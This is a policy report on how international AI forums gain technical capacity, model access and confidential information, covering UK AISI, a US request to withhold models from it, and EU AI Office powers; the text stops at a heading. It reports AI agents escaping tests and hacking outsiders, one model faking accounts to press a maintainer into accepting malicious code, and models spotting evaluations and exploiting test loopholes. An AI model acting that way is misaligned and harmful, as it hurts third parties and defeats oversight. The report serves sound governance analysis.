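# Technical capacity, model access and confidential information in international AI governance

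## What a forum needs to judge frontier AI risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, and the company that builds one is usually the first to learn what it can do. Governments also want to know, because a model that writes good software can also find ways to break into it, and a model with strong knowledge of biology might help somebody make a weapon. A forum is any body or standing process in which states address AI risk. Some countries have a safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Groups of states discuss the risks in the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the United Nations has bodies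 open to every state. Governments disagree about which of these forums should judge the risks.

When a company finds that its new model has a dangerous capability, a foreign ministry needs to know who can check the finding, who may hear the details, and who can act before the model goes on sale. Britain faced a version of this problem in April 2026. The American developer Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from general release because of its skill at finding software flaws. According to *Government publishes open letter to businesses*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, a select group of users, including AISI, received the model to test. AISI judged it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. On 15 April, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, that new models were becoming able to find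 weaknesses that used to require rare expertise. Ministries in other countries could read the letter but could not repeat AISI's test.

To do more than read such letters, a forum needs technical capacity, access to the model, and confidentiality arrangements that the information's owners trust. These depend on one another. Skilled staff without access can test only what the public can already buy. A company that doubts a forum's security will offer shallow access or none, which leaves the forum with little evidence. Deep access is wasted if the forum's staff cannot use it. The company's release date also limits the time available, so a forum that starts hiring or negotiating a secrecy agreement only when a company reports a problem has probably started too late.

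### Technical capacity

Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities start from a threat, such as an attack on a company's network, and turn it into tasks that a model can attempt. They give the model tools and instructions meant to bring out its best performance, a step they call elicitation. They run it many times, score the results and work out how much of the score is luck. The Canadian institute gives an example in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, Canada's industry ministry. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival model's score of 87 may not show that it is better.

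Judging frontier AI risk takes people whom AI companies also want to hire. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put its whole workforce at roughly 100 in May 2026 and reported that they came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The 2025 Spending Review pledged £240 million to the institute, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and the government announced a further £120 million ahead of the October 2026 Budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Canada's institute is a fairer guide to what a middle-sized country spends. The Canadian government launched it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, which is less per year than a tenth of AISI's annual budget.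 Many states have no such institute, and the UN's scientific panel on AI has found that most countries cannot assess frontier models at all.

The computing power used in a test affects its result. Evaluators normally cap how much an AI agent (a model working through a task on its own) may use. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) raised those caps, both the capability it measured and the apparent speed of progress changed. In July 2026 it warned that cheaper tests may understate what a model can do in a cyberattack and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A forum with a small budget is therefore likely to underestimate the risk. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities.

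*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) summarises advice from France's institute for evaluators who are short of time, computing power and access. The institute advises them to settle first which decision the test will inform and which results would change it, then to begin with light tests and go deeper where those give a signal. This is sensible, but light tests are the most likely to miss a capability that appears only when the model gets more computing power.

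Evaluators also need tests that developers have not seen. Once a set of questions is public, it can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well from memory. ISED warns that developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators have to withhold a large share of their questions. Tests on weapons or hacking can also be risky to publish because the correct answers may be instructions for causing harm. Because the best tests are not public, a new forum has to build its own or persuade an institute to share them.

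Secure facilities protect people outside the laboratory as well as the secrets in it. Evaluators often test cyber skills with safety filters off and internet access on. The AI Security Institute disclosed in its *Incident Report* of August 2026 that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, which required someone to be monitoring the traffic.

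Even a well-funded institute can miss things. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Countries without an institute may be able to borrow some expertise. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered AISI's capabilities to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The borrowed experts would still need a company's permission to access its models.

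### Levels of model access

Pre-release access lets an outside evaluator test a model before customers get it. Without it, an evaluator has only the access any customer has, and gets it too late to influence the release. The product's safeguards may hide what the model can do, and query limits may leave too few results for a firm conclusion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts deeper access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, according to how much of the model's internals the evaluator can see.

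With black-box access, the evaluator can only send the model questions and read the replies. Most third-party evaluations stop there, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). If the model carries out an attack in testing, that is strong evidence that it has the capability. A failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, because the developer may have trained the model to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the reply. Companies can help by switching the filters off and providing a "helpful-only" version, which has not had the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The evaluator can then estimate what the model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards. Access to reasoning records, the intermediate text a model produces on the way to an answer, also lets the evaluator distinguish a model that tried and failed from one that refused or held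 back.

Black-box testing relies on sampling, so it can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries on average, an evaluator who asks a thousand times has about a 37% chance of never seeing it. Grey-box access reduces this problem because it can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next fragment of text. The evaluator can use them to calculate the chance of a given answer without having to sample it. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own data. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that ordinary questions don't, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model could do if misused.

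White-box access lets an evaluator work inside the model, reading and altering its activations (the numbers passing through it as it works) and changing how further training adjusts it. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods exposed dangerous capabilities that questioning alone had missed. This access also carries the most risk for the company, since an evaluator may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, perhaps even its weights (the trained numbers that make it up). The company can avoid handing over a copy by having evaluators work on its premises or through an interface that leaves the weights on its servers. Evaluators need the company's permission unless the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights.

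Internal documents can provide information that testing cannot. A list of subjects left out of the training data indicates where to look for gaps in a model's knowledge. The company's own test reports can show whether a low score reflects a real limit or too little effort to elicit the model's capabilities, and whether the published figures came from a version with its safeguards on. Companies sometimes offer much less. OpenAI once gave the evaluator METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which was better than no disclosure, but METR had to trust the statement without being able to verify it.

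Evaluators also need enough time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025. In one to three weeks, an evaluator can run existing tests and catch obvious problems, but can seldom build a new test or repeat one that failed. Longer evaluations cause delay, and the company may keep changing the model in the meantime, so that the version on sale differs from the one the evaluator examined.

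Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates and white-box access for models that represent a step change, or where the decision to release depends on the result. The foreign ministry's case falls in the second group and so calls for white-box access, but current practice is mostly black-box access.

### Three kinds of confidential information

Deeper access gives evaluators more secret information. A confidentiality regime is an organisation's set of rules on who may see, store and pass on such information, with penalties for breaches. It has to cover material that belongs to different people and does different damage if it leaks.

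A leak of a company's trade secrets helps its competitors. These secrets include the model's design and how the company selects its training data. Evaluators can also learn details that nobody meant to disclose, such as a model's size, which they can work out from log-probabilities. Those who serve several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Other industries have long experience of managing these risks. They use non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire, logs of every file opened, and what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls clean teams, whose members see confidential material but take no part in their own organisation's competitive decisions.

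Security-sensitive findings are results that would help an attacker, such as a method for getting past a model's safeguards. The public would bear the harm from an attack, but it is less clear who owns the finding, because the evaluator discovered the weakness and the developer is the one who can repair it. A finding withheld from everyone would serve no purpose, so a forum has to decide how much to tell each audience. ISED proposes that developers receive the details they need for repairs, that trusted governments and institutes receive sensitive material under controls, and that the public receive a description too general for anyone to reconstruct the attack. This proposal depends heavily on who counts as "trusted", which is easier to decide among ten institutes than among all the members of the UN.

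State intelligence belongs to the government that collected it. It might be a report that a hostile group is trying to use a model for an attack. It might also be classified knowledge about which step in making a weapon most people fail at, which an evaluator would need to write a realistic test. A leak can expose the source, which may be a person in danger, so intelligence services expect a partner to ask before passing on their material. AISI shares its findings with national security partners, as well as with AI companies and international counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

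A single test report can contain several kinds of confidential information. If evaluators find that a model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a toxin, their report may describe how the company built the model, quote the prompts that worked, and explain from classified sources why that step matters. The three owners of this information would all have to agree before another state could read the full report, although the conclusion alone might be shared much more widely, as AISI's conclusion about Mythos was.

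Secrecy can also shelter a company from embarrassment. In November 2026, the British MP Liam Byrne told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Anthropic may have had good reasons, but outsiders cannot tell from the redacted text, which is an argument for letting somebody independent see the full version.

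### The forums

A forum's legal basis matters because a finding does not stop a release by itself. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and independent evaluators. For 154 of the 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk, companies had publicly documented no specific and proportionate response that they attributed to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of those problems without disclosing it, so the figure may overstate inaction. The low rate of government response is harder to explain this way. The paper looked for policy effects from 211 findings and documented them for 40, with binding action in only one case. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies gaps in the law, including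 the lack of a power to stop dangerous activity and of a statutory right of access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) points out that AISI depends on the goodwill of developers.

The table lists the main forums. The "institute network" began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and in December 2025 became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the network's first joint test used Llama-3.1 405B, a model with public weights, and was meant more to compare methods than to find new risks.

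| Forum | Members | Legal basis | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | United Kingdom | Part of a government department, with no power to compel access | Its own tests, some of them before release, by agreement with companies |
| European AI Office | The 27 EU states, through the European Commission | The AI Act, which binds companies offering models in the EU | Company documents, and evaluations under the Act |
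| Institute network | Nine countries and the EU | Voluntary cooperation | Members' own work and joint testing exercises |
| G7 | Seven states, with the EU taking part | Political declarations and a voluntary code for developers | Companies' reports about themselves |
| OECD | About 40 mostly high-income states | A founding treaty, with non-binding principles on AI | Company reports, government data and public reports of incidents |
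| UN Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts, under a UN of 193 states | A 2025 resolution of the General Assembly | Published research |
| US–China contacts | Two states | Understandings between governments | What each side chooses to tell the other |

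## The UK AI Security Institute and the September 2026 request to withhold models

Few public bodies have tested frontier models as much as AISI, and American companies usually give it access before release. In September 2026 that access was interrupted for several weeks because the United States government wanted its own agencies to test first. AISI's staff, budget and computers did not change during this period.

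### Testing by voluntary agreement

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023, where developers and governments agreed on testing as a way to manage the risks. Britain set up AISI the same month. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, covering their abilities in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology. Developers took part voluntarily.

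AISI's work shows what developers have accepted under these agreements. AISI tested Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI can also publish results on a model that hardly anyone can use, as it did for the first Mythos model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which describes a marked improvement in multi-stage simulated attacks. Because AISI also shares findings with other bodies, a developer has to trust all of them to keep its information confidential.

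These examples show only past practice, which is less binding than a contract. They don't show what AISI could demand if a developer changed its mind about access, or what a developer could do to stop a publication it didn't want. When a developer withheld a model in September, AISI had no legal remedy.

### American controls in the summer of 2026

The United States was building up its own testing in the same period. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said the terms of its 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI had been updated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of new models. It called for a "voluntary process" in which developers would share a model with the government 30 days before wider release, and it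 ruled out making that process a licensing regime, as *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* recounts.

The administration used a much stronger power that same month. The Commerce Department was worried that users could get past the guardrails on Anthropic's newest models, and the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a version with safeguards meant for general release. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models, which cut off its American customers as well. On 26 June, two weeks after the government stepped in, the department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes the first recipients as "a set of US organizations". AISI must have had Mythos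 5 by July, when it discovered that the model had attacked outsiders during a test. The ban on foreign nationals therefore did not keep AISI from using the model for long, if it ever applied to AISI.

In late June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, as Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI executives pointed out that the voluntary process in the executive order did not yet exist.

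According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the US government also began to require its approval for the lists of partners who receive restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House described participation as voluntary, but people who spoke to CNBC disagreed.

On 4 August the White House met technology leaders to settle the details of the review process. It covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). CBS News reported that the administration had still not published the resulting framework by 10 September. Unless Washington had briefed them privately, British officials could not look up how long an American review would take, which models it covered, or whether a foreign institute could test at the same time, all of which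 they would soon need to know.

### The models AISI did not get

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI beforehand. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. American vetting organisations did receive the model. Anthropic's announcement gave no reason for leaving AISI out, but it said that only a set of US organisations had access and that the company was working with the US government to extend this to more "domestic and international partners". The Cabinet Office responded that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes fears of a growing "protectionist"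 trend among US developers.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy within the White House. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Two days before the Politico report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get these models either, though neither company confirmed this.

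A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that the government wanted to make sure US systems were safe before developers shared the models with partners. The second was that the developers were "American companies", and the official added that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The first reason for keeping AISI waiting would no longer apply once officials had found and fixed weaknesses in American networks, but the second has no end point because it rests on the companies' nationality.

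The dates leave some doubt about who made the first decision to withhold a model. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes it to a White House order, but the public learned of the request more than three weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out. A private instruction before 1 September would explain the gap, and the official's remark about "every new frontier model" suggests there was one. OpenAI's Astra model is harder to explain, because AISI tested it in the week of its release, 3 September, even though OpenAI classed its cyber capability as "critical". Either US agencies had already finished with Astra or the policy was less uniform than the official suggested.

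AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, privately lobbied the Trump administration, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which carried Reuters' account, said American developers could again give AISI early access "without running afoul" of the administration. According to Butcher, the change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neither the companies nor President Trump's representatives immediately answered Reuters' questions.

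At that point the evidence for the reversal was one newspaper's report. Better evidence came in November with Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a section on AISI's testing in the system card, the safety document that Anthropic publishes with a model. AISI confirmed in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that it had tested a pre-release version. In 96% of cases, AISI found, the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. AISI had its access back, but good behaviour in such a test was weaker evidence than it would have been from a model that considered this less often.

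The restriction lasted about six weeks before it was reversed, counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 to the Telegraph's report. In that time, Anthropic and OpenAI launched at least four models between them that AISI reportedly did not get to test beforehand.

### Why a developer lets a foreign institute in

A developer that gives AISI access to its models takes on work and risk, so it needs something in return. Useful test results are part of that. AISI has tested many companies' models and can compare a new one with its rivals', which no single company can do. It also finds behaviour that a developer would much rather learn about from an evaluator than from a victim. In the hacking challenge that led to AISI's incident report, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the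 project's maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). Anthropic then did its own analysis to find out why the model had behaved this way.

The same incident gives a developer a reason for caution. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did in cyber tests, so it was partly responsible for letting the model reach outsiders. It has since changed that practice and tightened its monitoring and sandboxing (the barriers between a test and the outside world). AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, four weeks before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but there is little evidence that the incident led to that decision. American officials spoke about securing US systems and made no reported complaint about AISI's. OpenAI let AISI test Astra a month after the disclosure. Anthropic and AISI published their analyses of the incident on the same day in October, which suggests that they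 had not fallen out.

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies themselves lack "security that would prevent an adversarial country from stealing the models". If he is right, a hostile state may not need to go through AISI to get them. Even so, each additional organisation with access is another place from which a model or a finding could leak.

Concern for its reputation gives a company reasons both to accept outside testing and to limit it. A system card is more convincing when a respected institute has run an outside test, and newspapers noticed when Anthropic skipped one. But a company that expects an embarrassing result has a reason to offer less access or to argue for a vaguer publication. Reputational concern probably leads companies to accept some kind of test much more reliably than it leads them to grant the deep access that makes a test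 informative.

Market access gives Britain little leverage. A developer can sell in the UK without an AISI test, whereas European Union law can compel access to models. Foreign sales matter to Anthropic, which has said it is extending Project Glasswing, its programme for giving Mythos models to selected organisations, to about 150 new members in more than fifteen countries. The American government is best placed to interrupt those sales, as it showed in June.

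This makes the home government's consent the most important condition. A developer that refuses AISI access risks bad press and a complaint from a British minister, while one that defies Washington risks export controls that can take its best product off the market. The White House could therefore call its September request voluntary and still expect Anthropic to comply. AISI's earlier work for developers, its reputation and its repairs to its security did not prevent the interruption, and a minister had to lobby to end it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longer. It received Mythos 5 three months late, after both Anthropic and the US government had limited access, according to Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen*.

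### What evaluators see and whether companies respond

An evaluator that gains access may still not see everything, and what it misses can change its judgement. In October 2026 the American evaluator METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts in ways its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

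METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have agreed with METR that the risk was low but been wrong about how long it would stay low. If the risk is low because monitoring is good, the next model may be safe too, but if it is low because the models are not capable enough to do serious damage, the protection shrinks with each release. A foreign ministry that is told only that the risk is "low" cannot know which explanation applies, so it also needs the evaluator's reasons, including any based on material the ministry is not allowed to see.

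Access also achieves little if nobody acts on the results. The Belfer Center study tried to measure this from public documents. Its researchers collected 1,120 findings about frontier models from reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. They narrowed these to 211 adverse findings, each about an identifiable model or developer and each describing something that could be a credible hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. Using developers' standards was sensible because it makes the findings harder for a company to dismiss as other people's concerns.

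The researchers counted a company as having responded to a finding only if it had publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and had explicitly linked that measure to the finding. Few of the findings that pointed to a significant risk received such a response.

The strict test misses repairs that companies make quietly, which they have good reason to do because a detailed announcement could help attackers who are still using an older version. The sample includes only published reports, so it also misses what AISI tells developers and governments in confidence, which may be where its work has most effect. The study is better evidence that outsiders cannot check whether companies respond than that companies ignore what they hear.

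Being unable to check is, though, a serious problem in itself for a government. The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. The October reversal restored AISI's access on the same voluntary terms as before. It did not require developers to respond to AISI's findings or allow AISI to check later whether a repair had worked.

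### The case for testing at home first

The security argument for an American head start is reasonable. A model that is very good at finding software flaws will find them in government networks, hospitals and power companies. If US agencies have it first, they can look for the worst weaknesses and start repairing them while few people have the model or know what it can do. Each additional evaluator adds staff, computers and test environments that might fail, and AISI's summer incident showed that even a capable institute can lose control of a test.

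The US government can also act on what it finds. In June it used export controls to restrict Mythos 5, whereas AISI can only advise developers. It therefore makes some sense for a dangerous-capability finding to go first to the government that can stop a release. Developers might prefer this too, since dealing with one government first is simpler than answering several sets of questions in the last weeks before a launch.

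The effect of a US head start depends largely on how long it lasts. Suppose that US agencies received a model 30 days before release, as the June executive order envisaged, and spent the EU code's 20 business days on it. If AISI had to wait for them to finish, it would have a day or two before the launch, enough for only a few existing tests. Unless the developer agreed to postpone the release, the US agencies would in practice be the only ones to evaluate the model beforehand.

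Other countries also have systems to protect. The original Mythos model led to crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers, and Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said it deserved "the attention of all the finance ministers". British banks and hospitals run much of the same software as American ones. If US agencies find a flaw and fix it only on their own networks, it remains open everywhere else, and an attacker may find it with another model. The review covers only closed models, so a developer can release an open-weight model to everyone, including hostile states, without going through it.

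The Trump administration wants US developers to lead the world and has favoured letting them largely regulate themselves, although its AI task force said on 9 October that they must report security incidents. It may therefore be slow to find fault with a leading US developer, or may find fault for reasons that have little to do with safety. An institute in another country has different interests and tests. These don't make it right more often, but a disagreement between two evaluators gives a government more to investigate than a single favourable report would.

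The effect would be worse if other governments adopted the American rule. China could insist on testing Chinese models before any foreigner saw them, and no forum outside the developer's country could then count on having evidence before a release. AISI regained access because Britain is a close American ally with a minister who could lobby in Washington and an institute whose results the companies value, whereas most UN members have none of these advantages.

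The security reason justifies giving the people who defend American networks a short, fixed head start, perhaps a week or two, but not making AISI wait for the whole review, particularly when the US government has not published the rules. Testing in parallel after that head start would take longer to arrange, and the two governments would have to agree on how AISI secures a model. They could settle those terms more easily before the next model arrives than in the weeks before a launch.

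## The European AI Office and access by law

Since 2 August 2026, the European AI Office has had the legal power over access that AISI lacks. The Office is part of the European Commission and supervises the most capable models for all 27 EU states. It can demand access to a model, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. This makes the Office the best available test of whether a body serving many countries can compel a developer to give it access. Public accounts of the first four months describe requests for information but no evaluation under the new powers. In that time a different EU agency tested two of the strongest models, but the companies had agreed to the tests and customers already had both models.

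### From documents to the model itself

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. Companies have extra duties for models that may pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists these extra duties as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

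Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, the Commission can start by asking a company for the documents the Act requires the company to keep, and for any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and a deadline.

*Article 92*, in the same European Commission edition, allows the Office to take the bigger step of evaluating the model if the company's answers were not enough to show whether it complies, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. The second ground could save weeks because it does not require a round of document requests first. The Office must consult the European AI Board, where the member states are represented, but does not need the Board's approval. It can then request access through an API, the interface by which other software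 uses a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording looks broad enough for grey-box and white-box testing, though a company could dispute how much access a particular evaluation needs. A further regulation on the technical means of access and the choice of outside experts took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

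If the Office finds a serious problem, the Commission can order the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). These would be the kind of documented response that the Belfer Center's researchers seldom found.

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. Refusing access to a model carries the same maximum fine as breaking the Act's other rules on models, so a company that hides a dangerous model can't count on a smaller fine. Before fining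 a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. The threat of a fine may deter companies from refusing access, but the process is too slow to secure access to a model due for release next week.

### The scientific panel

The Office can call on a panel of 60 independent experts, which first met shortly before enforcement began. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) reserves at least four-fifths of the seats for nationals of EU countries and their partners in the European Economic Area. Each of these countries gets between one and three seats if suitable candidates apply.

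The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a model if a majority of its members agree (31 votes when all 60 seats are filled). Once the Office has all the information it asks for, it has two weeks to decide whether to act. With the backing of a third of its members, the panel can also ask the Commission to obtain documents from a company. Only the expert leading the task and the contributors, normally two, may read what the company sends. This protects the company's secrets, but it could leave most of the experts voting on an alert relying on a summary of the best evidence.

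Even if everything goes smoothly, the process could take eight weeks from the alert. The Office might take its two weeks, give the company two more to provide access, and then test for the code of practice's 20 business days. This does not include the time the panel needs to notice the problem and vote. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 a little over two months after Mythos 5.1, so the Office might only just finish testing one model before the next arrived, provided that nobody raised a legal objection.

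### Keeping secrets among 27 states

The Act's main confidentiality rule is Article 78 (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). It obliges everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, national security interests and classified information. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must store it securely, and must delete it once they no longer need it. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a graduated arrangement in which the public gets a summary of the training content and narrower audiences get sensitive details in confidence.

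National governments are mostly outside the small group with access to general-purpose models. Their market surveillance authorities, which police AI products, can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission. But the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and where one company makes both the model and the product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Office generally supervises the product too. Member states hear about the Office's work through the Board. The Office consults the Board before an evaluation and informs it before acting on an alert, but Article 92 gives the Board no right to see the results. A developer that gives the Office access to a model therefore has to trust Commission staff and a few experts, which is a much smaller demand than trusting 27 governments.

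Many governments were slow to prepare for their own role. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, as Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

The penalties for a leak are weak compared with the duties. Panel members sign a declaration of confidentiality, and the Commission can dismiss one who breaks it or take other "appropriate measures". Dismissal is a mild punishment for leaking a working attack method, although national criminal law may add further penalties. The Commission must publish the experts' names and CVs, which helps the public check for conflicts of interest but also gives foreign intelligence services a list of people to approach.

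Article 78 also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under agreements that protect it adequately. This could one day allow the Office to compare results with other countries. AISI might not qualify, since it tests models but isn't a regulator.

### What the code of practice adds

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to write a framework setting out which risks they would accept, evaluate each model against it, and report serious incidents. They also agree to give the AI Office a report on the model by the time it reaches the EU market, and to use independent outside evaluators. They can skip the outside evaluators if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if they search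 early and find nobody qualified. Evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could apply quite often. The code gives the Office the developer's own account of its tests, without access to the model itself.

Signatories of the code include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter in 2025. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send other companies more requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act and must show in another way that it meets them.

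### The first four months of enforcement

The Office's powers took effect during a crisis. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned about the OpenAI breach from a company blog post. On 31 July the Commission said it was in talks with both companies, Reuters reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (via Foo).

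The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions about the duties that apply to such models. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed out that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

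In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The Office had found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report. It is unclear whether these questions were part of the August round or came later. Either way, they went further than the voluntary system, because a company risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer to a formal request. If the answers are also insufficient, the Office will have the first of the two grounds for an evaluation.

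### How the EU got Mythos 5

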